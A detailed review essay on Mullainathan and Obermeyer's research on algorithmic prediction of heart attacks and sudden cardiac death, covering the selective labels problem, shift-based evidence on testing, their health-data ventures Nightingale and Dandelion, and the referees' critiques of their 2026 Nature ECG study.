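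The researchers couldn't settle the disagreement by looking up test results, because untested patients have none. Results exist only for the patients whom doctors chose to test, and doctors may choose for reasons missing from the data. This is called the selective labels problem. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied 2,738 positive tests among the high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested, an absurd number given that the held-out data contained only 266. When the researchers built a second model that included ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients, so doctors evidently had good reasons for many of their decisions.

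Mullainathan and Obermeyer examined what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. A missed blockage tends to cause trouble soon, so they counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and later diagnoses of a blockage with laboratory evidence of heart damage. They compared the rate of these adverse events with 2 percent, the risk at which widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test. The rate was 1.1 percent among all untested patients, but 15.6 percent in the highest of ten risk groups. That group is only 0.15 percent of the untested, at most about 90 visits and 14 adverse events, so the exact rate is uncertain. The top two groups together had six times as many visits as the top group alone and a rate of 8.3 percent, about four times the threshold.

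Doctors might have recognised the danger and decided that these patients were too frail to treat. To check, the researchers looked at whether doctors had ordered two cheap tests that they use for almost anyone they suspect of a heart problem, including people too frail for surgery. The tests are an ECG and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. In the riskiest of four groups, 7.5 percent of all untested patients had an adverse event, compared with 4.3 percent of those without an ECG and 6.6 percent of those without a troponin test. The lower rates show that doctors had information that the model lacked, but they also missed patients whom they apparently never suspected.

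The researchers repeated the analysis on 4.4 million Medicare visits from 2009 to 2013 and classified 52.6 percent of the tests as overtesting. An earlier draft, *Who is Tested for Heart Attack and Who Should Be* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019), had relied on Medicare claims, which are weaker evidence of undertesting because they lack ECGs and laboratory results. In the final version, 3.8 percent of the highest-risk untested Medicare patients had a diagnosed event and another 1.5 percent died, a total of 5.3 percent. Mullainathan and Obermeyer give the same 5.3 percent for all untested Medicare patients. Unless one of these figures is mislabelled, the high-risk patients did no worse than untested patients overall.

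### Does more testing save lives?

Even a high rate of heart trouble doesn't prove that a test would have prevented it. The best evidence would come from testing some high-risk patients at random. As a substitute, the researchers used differences between shifts at the triage desk, where nurses assess each arrival. What the nurses notice and pass on can affect whether the doctor orders a test, so a patient's chance of getting one depends partly on when he or she happens to arrive. For each of 123,289 patients, the researchers calculated the testing rate among everyone else on the same shift. They then estimated

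death within a year = β₀ + β₁(shift testing rate) + β₂(predicted risk) + β₃(shift testing rate × predicted risk) + controls for date and time

When they left out the β₃ term, the shift's testing rate had no detectable effect on deaths or later heart problems. β₃ was negative when included, meaning that more testing went with fewer deaths as predicted risk rose. In the highest-risk fifth from the table, one-year mortality was 2.6 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a 34 percent reduction. The paper's introduction gives 2.5 points and 32 percent. These patients make up only 1 or 2 percent of arrivals, according to Obermeyer's slides, so a benefit to them hardly changes the average.

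This comparison is fair only if the shifts don't differ in other ways that affect survival. Patients on high- and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, race, income and risk factors for heart disease, and their predicted risk differed negligibly. But a more alert triage team might also catch other dangerous illnesses, which would make testing appear to save more lives than it does. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that such a team would help many kinds of patients, not only those at high risk of a blockage. Their reply is only partly convincing, because the high-risk patients had a 7.7 percent chance of dying within the year, against 1.6 percent overall, so they had more to gain from good care of any kind.

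The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Doctors tested 5.8 percent of the highest-risk patients on the lowest-testing quarter of shifts and 32.3 percent on the highest-testing quarter. If the mortality estimate refers to a similar difference in testing, about ten extra tests prevented one death. Ten tests of such patients would find about four blockages. The researchers' cost calculation assumes that treatment removes a quarter of the harm. At that rate, treatment would save one of those four patients only if nearly all of them would otherwise have died within the year. Perhaps suspecting a blockage led doctors to provide other useful care, such as drugs or closer monitoring. The true effect could also be much smaller, since the standard error of β₃ is nearly half the estimate.

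### Why doctors misjudge risk

Mullainathan and Obermeyer call their work on the psychology of these errors exploratory. They first asked whether doctors use too simple a model of risk. They built linear models with different numbers of variables and checked how well each predicted the test results and doctors' decisions to test. A model with 224 variables best predicted blockages, but one with only 49 best predicted whom doctors would test. The extra information in the larger model helped identify patients with blockages but had no detectable relation to doctors' choices. Doctors mostly gave the 49 variables sensible weights. These results differ from an older view in psychology, associated with Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl, that people do worse than statistical models because their judgments are too complicated.

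Doctors also gave some features too much weight. Among patients with the same predicted risk, they were 16 percentage points more likely to test those with chest pain. Symptoms in general counted for too much, and past laboratory results and vital signs, which are harder to take in at a glance, counted for too little. One possible cause is representativeness, the habit of judging how likely something is by how typical it looks. Instead of the true probability of a blockage B given a symptom M, the doctor would use

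P(B | M) × g(P(M | B) / P(M | no B))

where g increases with the ratio inside it. The ratio measures how much more common the symptom is among people with a blockage than among people without one. Doctors would then overestimate the risk for a patient with chest pain and underestimate it for someone whose main complaint was dizziness or nausea. In the data, they were 16.2 points more likely to test the patients with the most risk from typical symptoms than their overall risk would justify.

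The chest-pain result has other possible explanations. Patients with chest pain may look ill in ways that the data don't capture. Missed heart attacks are a leading cause of malpractice claims, and doctors may especially fear a lawsuit after sending home someone with the textbook symptom. That fear could explain extra tests for chest pain, but not why doctors fail to test high-risk patients with other symptoms.

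### Why incentives to test less can backfire

Differences between shifts suggest that an incentive to test less would remove valuable tests along with wasteful ones. Testing of the lowest-risk patients was 87 percent lower on low-testing shifts than on high-testing ones, and testing of the highest-risk patients was 82 percent lower. Medicare data on hospitals showed a similar pattern. If doctors judged risk correctly and simply tested too readily, they would cut the least useful tests first. But when they misjudge risk, some of the tests that seem least useful to them are valuable. A shortage of testing facilities could also cause undertesting, but a patient's chance of a test did not depend on how many tests the hospital had done in the 12 to 28 hours before the visit.

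The 2018 draft was titled *Are We Over-Testing?*, but by 2022 Mullainathan and Obermeyer were arguing that the main question is who gets tested, not how many. In their conservative simulation, doctors would drop 62 of every 100 current tests and add 16 for high-risk patients they now miss. Total testing would fall by 47 percent, and the cost per life-year would fall from $89,714 to $59,390. The simulation adds the 16 tests by raising the testing rate for the highest-risk patients to 32.3 percent, the rate on the highest-testing shifts. The researchers don't recommend testing all of these patients, because they have no evidence about what would happen at higher rates. Under a looser assumption about who benefits, doctors would add almost as many tests as they now order, so the amount of undertesting remains very uncertain.

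### From finding errors to correcting them

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (2024), Mullainathan, Jens Ludwig and the economist Ashesh Rambachan calculated the marginal value of public funds for algorithms in medicine, criminal justice, education and regulation. This measure divides the benefit to the people affected by the net cost to the government. Each ratio was infinite, because the algorithm would provide benefits at no net cost to the government. They took this as a reason to spend more on developing and evaluating algorithms, not as proof that governments should widely adopt these particular ones. A better forecast of heart attacks has value only if doctors act on it and make better decisions as a result.

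Trials of other tools show that giving doctors AI predictions does not always change care or improve outcomes. In a large South Australian trial, AI support for diagnosing suspected heart attacks did not improve patients' outcomes (Healio, 2024), though it was safe and led to more evidence-based care (Medical Xpress, 2024). In a Dutch trial of 1,303 emergency patients, doctors who saw a machine-learning risk score after making a preliminary plan rarely changed the patient's care, according to ReachMD. But in a Taiwanese trial of nearly 16,000 patients, AI alerts to doctors about worrying ECGs reduced deaths by 17 percent, according to the cardiologist Eric Topol. Timing may matter, since an urgent alert is harder to ignore than a score that arrives after the doctor has made a plan.

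Later research has also extended parts of the heart-attack study, although nobody seems to have repeated its shift experiment at another hospital. Abaluck, Agha and Chan studied treatment to prevent strokes, using eight randomised trials to estimate which patients would benefit. They found that measurable differences in benefit did not justify most of doctors' departures from guidelines, and that following the guidelines more strictly could prevent 24 percent more strokes. In 2025 Antonius Büscher and colleagues presented a model that uses ECGs to predict which emergency patients will need a blocked artery reopened, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ACC.25 Science Presents New Applications For AI in the Clinical Setting* (2025). They drew on 144,691 emergency visits and used ECG data, which the pair's main model lacked.

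As far as the public record shows, no one has published a trial result for the pair's own algorithm. In February 2022 Baicker and Obermeyer wrote that they were already undertaking a randomised trial. An undated NBER notice describes the trial, called HeartSpot, as planned for "the coming period". In 2024 the National Institutes of Health gave the NBER $280,729 for a randomised evaluation in a large health system (NIH, *Project 1*, 2024). That grant is for patients with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, whom Mullainathan and Obermeyer had largely excluded from the original study, so good results would not directly confirm the original findings. In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare* (2025), his written testimony to Congress, Obermeyer cited the heart-attack study as an example of how AI can improve care and reduce costs. He reported no trial result for the tool, and acknowledged in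 a footnote that only a randomised trial can show how an AI tool affects patients' health.

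## What have they built to open up health data, and what has it produced?

Few hospitals use tools like the heart-attack algorithm. In their chapter *Health Data Platforms*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that the main reason is a shortage of usable clinical data. Their two organisations for supplying such data, Nightingale Open Science and Dandelion Health, both contributed to their 2026 study of sudden cardiac death.

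### Is a lack of data the main obstacle?

The chapter takes the heart-attack algorithm as its example and rejects the usual explanations. The pair argue that money shouldn't stop a hospital from adopting the algorithm. A hospital that charges for each service would profit from finding more high-risk patients, who often need expensive procedures. One that receives a fixed sum per patient would save money by dropping useless tests. Nor do they blame regulation, since the US regulator had already approved hundreds of medical AI and software products. The doctors the pair met while planning their trial seemed eager for tools that would improve their work, if data convinced them the tools would help.

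Getting the data, by contrast, had taken years, partly because of the access rules. Hospitals also keep scans and heart tracings in several storage systems, and some suppliers charge hospitals for each of their own images they retrieve. Many hospitals delete or overwrite recordings to save space. Mullainathan and Obermeyer don't think privacy fully explains the shortage, because hospitals can remove patients' identities and keep the data on secure computers. They blame incentives, because open data would benefit everyone in the long run but no single hospital gains enough to justify the work of providing it.

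Their case against the other explanations is weaker. The algorithm recommends dropping some tests and adding others, so each kind of hospital has a financial reason to follow only half of its advice. The regulator's approvals don't show that approval is cheap or that insurers will pay for an approved product. The claim that doctors are eager rests on the researchers' own impression, and the results of the Dutch emergency trial count against it. Their own example also counts partly against them, because by 2022 they had the data and a working algorithm but still needed a trial to show that it helped patients.

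In *Comment on "Health Data Platforms"*, a mathematician, a neurosurgeon and a statistician agreed with the chapter that getting data out of hospitals is a major challenge, but they ranked putting models into use alongside it (Papyan, Donoho and Donoho, 2024). Dandelion's chief executive, Elliott Green, described a similar mix of problems in *Five Health Systems Picking Dandelion Health To Advance Clinical AI* (Borfitz, 2024). He said the company's founders saw that nobody had a good plan for making medical algorithms trustworthy or getting paid for them, and concluded that the underlying problem was access to the right data. None of them measured how often each obstacle stops a product from reaching patients, so the claim that data matter most is a judgment.

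Obermeyer and Mullainathan also have a financial interest in this judgment. A footnote to the chapter discloses that both co-founded Dandelion and hold equity in it, so they stand to profit if companies see data as the main obstacle and pay Dandelion to remove it. Their argument may still be right, and their trouble with hospital records began long before the company existed. But their stake is a good reason to want outside evidence, especially for their claim that payment, regulation and doctors' habits matter less than data.

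### Nightingale Open Science

The non-profit Nightingale opened in December 2021 with $6 million in funding. Its main backer was Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to Tech Brew's *A 40 terabyte dataset could make AI more useful to doctors* (2022). Nightingale works with hospitals to assemble medical images, such as X-rays, ECGs and pictures of biopsies, and removes the patients' identities. Chicago Booth's *Nightingale Open Science* says every image comes with at least one record of what happened to the patient, rather than a doctor's interpretation of the image. For a breast biopsy, the record might show whether the cancer later spread.

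The founders chose images because doctors are unlikely to use all the information in them, whereas doctors write diagnoses and notes themselves. Images are also easier to compare across hospitals. A chest X-ray taken in India looks much like one taken in San Francisco, but hospitals vary widely in how they record a diagnosis. To get access, researchers must prove their identity, show that they can handle sensitive data and sign an agreement, but they don't need approval for each project. They work on Nightingale's cloud system, can't download anything and may not use the data commercially.

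Nightingale's founders hoped that many teams would compete on the same problem, with the same data and the same measure of success. Papyan and colleagues credit this arrangement, more than any particular technique, for decades of progress in speech and image recognition. They warned that Nightingale lacked a reward for the winners, such as the $1 million that Netflix gave the team that best predicted its customers' film ratings. They also thought $1 an hour for a graphics processor was too expensive for academics, and urged Nightingale to add images without outcomes, which are far more plentiful. A model can learn a lot about the general appearance of X-rays from such images, but it still needs outcomes to learn which features precede a death.

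By April 2024 the collection had grown to 160 terabytes and had users in more than 50 countries, according to Chicago Booth's *Nightingale Open Science Expands Data Access* (2024). Its data came from hospitals and universities including Providence, Stanford, Brigham and Women's Hospital and National Taiwan University. Nightingale also began letting partner universities keep the data on their own computers, which partly answers the complaint about cost. One of the first partners was Computational Precision Health, a joint programme of UC San Francisco and UC Berkeley. It has since taken a lead role in hosting the collection with Booth's Center for Applied AI, as Chicago Booth's *Partnering to Advance the Future of AI in Health* describes. The programme's researchers and students can use more than 400,000 images for free, according to UCSF UC Berkeley Computational Precision Health's *Nightingale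 Open Science*.

### Dandelion Health

Dandelion was founded in 2020. AI companies working on radiology had been asking Green and Niyum Gandhi, a hospital finance executive, for access to hospital data. The two men then met Mullainathan and Obermeyer, whose racial-bias study inspired the company, according to Borfitz. The first three health systems to join were Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, Sanford Health in South Dakota and Texas Health Resources. Montefiore Einstein (2025), in the Bronx, announced in October 2025 that it had joined them. The health systems supply medical records, doctors' notes, scans and heart tracings, and receive a share of the revenue when Dandelion's customers lease access to the data.

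In *Our Ethics Statement*, Dandelion Health promises to remove patients' identities before the data leave a hospital's systems. Customers can't download or copy the data, and the hospitals review every request. In their chapter, Mullainathan and Obermeyer base this approach on the Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of research ethics, whose principles they list as privacy, doing more good than harm, and justice. But the report's first principle is respect for persons, which it applies mainly through informed consent. Dandelion's statement gives hospitals a say over each use but doesn't mention asking patients. Any objection to using the data without patients' consent is ethical rather than legal, because US privacy law doesn't require consent once the data no longer identify them.

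In 2023 Dandelion Health, where Obermeyer is chief science officer, launched a free service that tested other developers' ECG algorithms for accuracy and racial bias. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation funded the service. Dandelion's business has since moved towards drug companies. When Dandelion Health (2026) announced $14 million in funding in May 2026, it described itself as a platform for life sciences, with data from 73 hospitals and more than 15 million patients. Two of its three main products help drug makers design trials and study how diseases develop, and the third tests AI algorithms.

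This is an awkward change, because the chapter had criticised other data consortia for pursuing drug companies' budgets instead of helping developers build AI products. It is also hard to reconcile with the ethics statement, which says Dandelion leases data only for developing AI products that improve patient care. The company does still work with AI developers. HLTH's *Dandelion Health Secures $14M Series A Led by Healthier Capital* (2026) reports that it added another firm's heart-ultrasound software to its marketplace in April 2026. But if data were the main thing holding such developers back, one might expect them to be its most important customers, though perhaps drug companies have more money to spend.

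### Training a model on death certificates

The pair's largest recent study uses data from both organisations. Obermeyer and Mullainathan wrote *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (*Nature*, June 2026) with Schubert, Ross and Lingman. Sudden cardiac death kills about 300,000 Americans a year, often when a dangerous rhythm stops the heart from pumping. An implanted defibrillator can detect the rhythm and stop it with a shock. Doctors decide who gets one largely from left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), an ultrasound measure of the heart's pumping. Obermeyer told *Scientific American* (*AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*) that many people who die suddenly never had the ultrasound or had a normal result. Most of the defibrillators that doctors implant based on LVEF never fire.

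The researchers obtained 441,614 ECGs from Halland, a region of Sweden, and linked them to death certificates. Unlike a cardiologist's reading, a death certificate records what later happened to the patient, whether or not any doctor had suspected a problem. Using death certificates as labels also avoids much of the selective labels problem that complicated the heart-attack study, because Sweden registers the deaths of people whom doctors never tested. The label is still a proxy, since whoever judges why a person died suddenly may be wrong. The data also include only people who had some reason to get an ECG.

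The model was a standard 64-layer neural network. "There's nothing interesting about it," Obermeyer told Scientific American, adding that the interesting part was the data. This supports the pair's argument about research, though not about adoption. However, the Swedish data came from a public health system through an unusual arrangement. Nightingale and Dandelion provided only the tests abroad.

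| Test data | Supplied through | Outcome predicted | ECGs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halland, Sweden | Regional health system | Sudden cardiac death | 119,541 | 0.872 |
| Sharp HealthCare, US | Dandelion | Recorded dangerous rhythm | 251,858 | 0.822 |
| National Taiwan University Hospital | Nightingale | Cardiac arrest from a dangerous rhythm | 4,107 | 0.767 |

The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Taiwanese figure is the least certain, because fewer than 100 of the ECGs came from people who later had a cardiac arrest.

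In Sweden, the model flagged 2.2 percent of the sample as high-risk, and 7.0 percent of that group died suddenly within a year, according to Patient Care's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026). Low LVEF identified 1.9 percent of the sample, with a death rate of 4.6 percent. Per 10,000 ECGs, the model would flag 220, with about 15 sudden deaths among them, while LVEF would flag 190, with about 9. The model would still miss most sudden deaths, roughly 35 of 50 per 10,000 ECGs, based on the overall rate of about 0.5 percent reported in an earlier version of the study.

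Of the patients the model flagged, 86.1 percent had not been identified by LVEF. Some of them had never had an ultrasound, so the figure does not show how often the test was wrong. In the earlier version, people without an ultrasound made up more than half of the flagged group. A fairer comparison includes only patients whose measured LVEF was normal. Among these, the patients the model flagged had a sudden death rate of 6.4 percent, still higher than the rate among patients with low LVEF.

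### What the referees questioned

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the researchers' replies in a *Peer Review File*. One referee objected that the foreign data measured different things. The American outcome was a dangerous heart rhythm, which can stop by itself, and the Taiwanese data compared selected arrest cases with other emergency patients. The referee suggested moving the tests on these data to a supplement or dropping them. The researchers added warnings but kept the tests in the main text, arguing that no single measure of sudden cardiac death is perfect and that a model that predicts several of them is more believable. Their reply is reasonable, but neither test shows whether flagged patients outside Sweden would die suddenly at a rate close to 7 percent a year.

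The same referee asked why the model predicted dangerous rhythms better in the US than in Sweden, where it had been trained. The researchers suggested that risk varies more among Americans, which makes high-risk patients easier to pick out. They also pointed out that US hospitals earn more when they document these rhythms and so probably look harder for them. If so, a recorded rhythm has the same weakness as a recorded stroke, because it depends partly on who gets monitored.

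Another referee asked how a new hospital would decide whom to flag. The researchers had chosen their Swedish cutoff so that the flagged group would have a death rate similar to that of untreated patients in defibrillator trials. But they had flagged the riskiest 1.8 percent in each country, which requires knowing how risk is distributed there. In response, they applied the Swedish cutoff, a predicted risk of 4 percent, in every country. It flagged 22.6 percent of the American ECGs, and 10.9 percent of that group had a dangerous rhythm within a year. Few hospitals could follow up more than a fifth of the people who have an ECG, and the researchers accept that each hospital would have to adjust the cutoff to its capacity. In the final version, the rate was 29.1 percent among the riskiest 2.2 percent of American ECGs, compared with 3.8 percent overall, as Patient Care reports.

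During the review, the researchers had not yet touched 40 percent of the Swedish data. They had trained the model on 30 percent and tested it on another 30 percent. They told the editor that they would retrain it on both parts in exactly the same way, allow no further changes, and then run it on the untouched 40 percent. The published Swedish results come from that run. The AUC rose from 0.837 to 0.872, perhaps because the model had twice as much training data. An overfitted model would have done worse on the new data.

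A referee was also disappointed that the researchers would not release the trained model. They replied that they wanted to, but were unsure how European privacy law would apply to a model trained on Swedish patients' data. They have published their code, and anyone can apply to use the Taiwanese data through Nightingale. Obermeyer and Mullainathan advocate open data, but outsiders can't fully check their main result without the model or the Swedish records.

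### Would defibrillators help the flagged patients?

Some patients already had defibrillators, so the researchers could compare their death rates with those of patients who did not. In simplified form, they estimated

death within a year = β₀ + β₁(flagged) + β₂(defibrillator) + β₃(flagged × defibrillator)

Doctors give defibrillators to people they believe are in danger, which can make the devices look harmful. The β₂ term absorbs some of this effect, and β₃ then measures whether flagged patients with a device died less often than their risk and their device would separately predict. Dockrill (2026) reports in *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death* that, in the final version, these patients' rate of sudden cardiac death was 54.4 percent lower than expected.

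The researchers told the referees that the same method, applied to patients with low LVEF, produced an estimate close to the results of randomised trials. But the estimate for flagged patients would be too favourable if doctors had chosen the healthier ones for surgery. The researchers say only randomised trials can show whether the devices help flagged patients.

### A pattern in lead aVL

The researchers also built a second, generative model that could produce realistic ECGs, to find out which ECG features the first model was using. They used it to change a low-risk patient's tracing step by step until the first model scored it as high-risk. Cardiologists were familiar with most of the changes, but not with a slurring near the end of the main spike in lead aVL, one of the 12 views of the heart that a standard ECG records.

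A referee was surprised that one lead should matter so much, so the researchers trained 12 more models, each on a single lead. Their AUCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.82, against 0.84 for all the leads together, and aVL did not stand out. Simple measurements of the slurring predicted sudden death only slightly better than chance, with AUCs of about 0.6, so the slurring is more useful as a clue to the cause than as a test. These measurements worked about as well in most other leads. The pattern is easiest for a person to see in aVL, but the electrical disturbance behind it seems to affect much of the heart.

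One possible cause is fibrosis, or scarring, which can disrupt electrical signals. Scientific American reports that heart scans of some high-risk patients showed subtle, widespread fibrosis, but that nobody has yet confirmed the link with biopsies. Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins who reviewed the paper and wrote a commentary on it, was most impressed that a model had found something new in a test that doctors have read for more than a century.

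Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist who directs a centre for cardiac arrest prevention at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and had no part in the study, told Scientific American that doctors need much more research before using such findings to choose patients for defibrillators. Obermeyer agrees that nobody should get a defibrillator because of the model alone, and suggests using the model to decide who needs further tests. In a follow-up study, clinicians will contact people with high-risk ECGs and offer them a patch that continuously monitors the heart, according to HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026).
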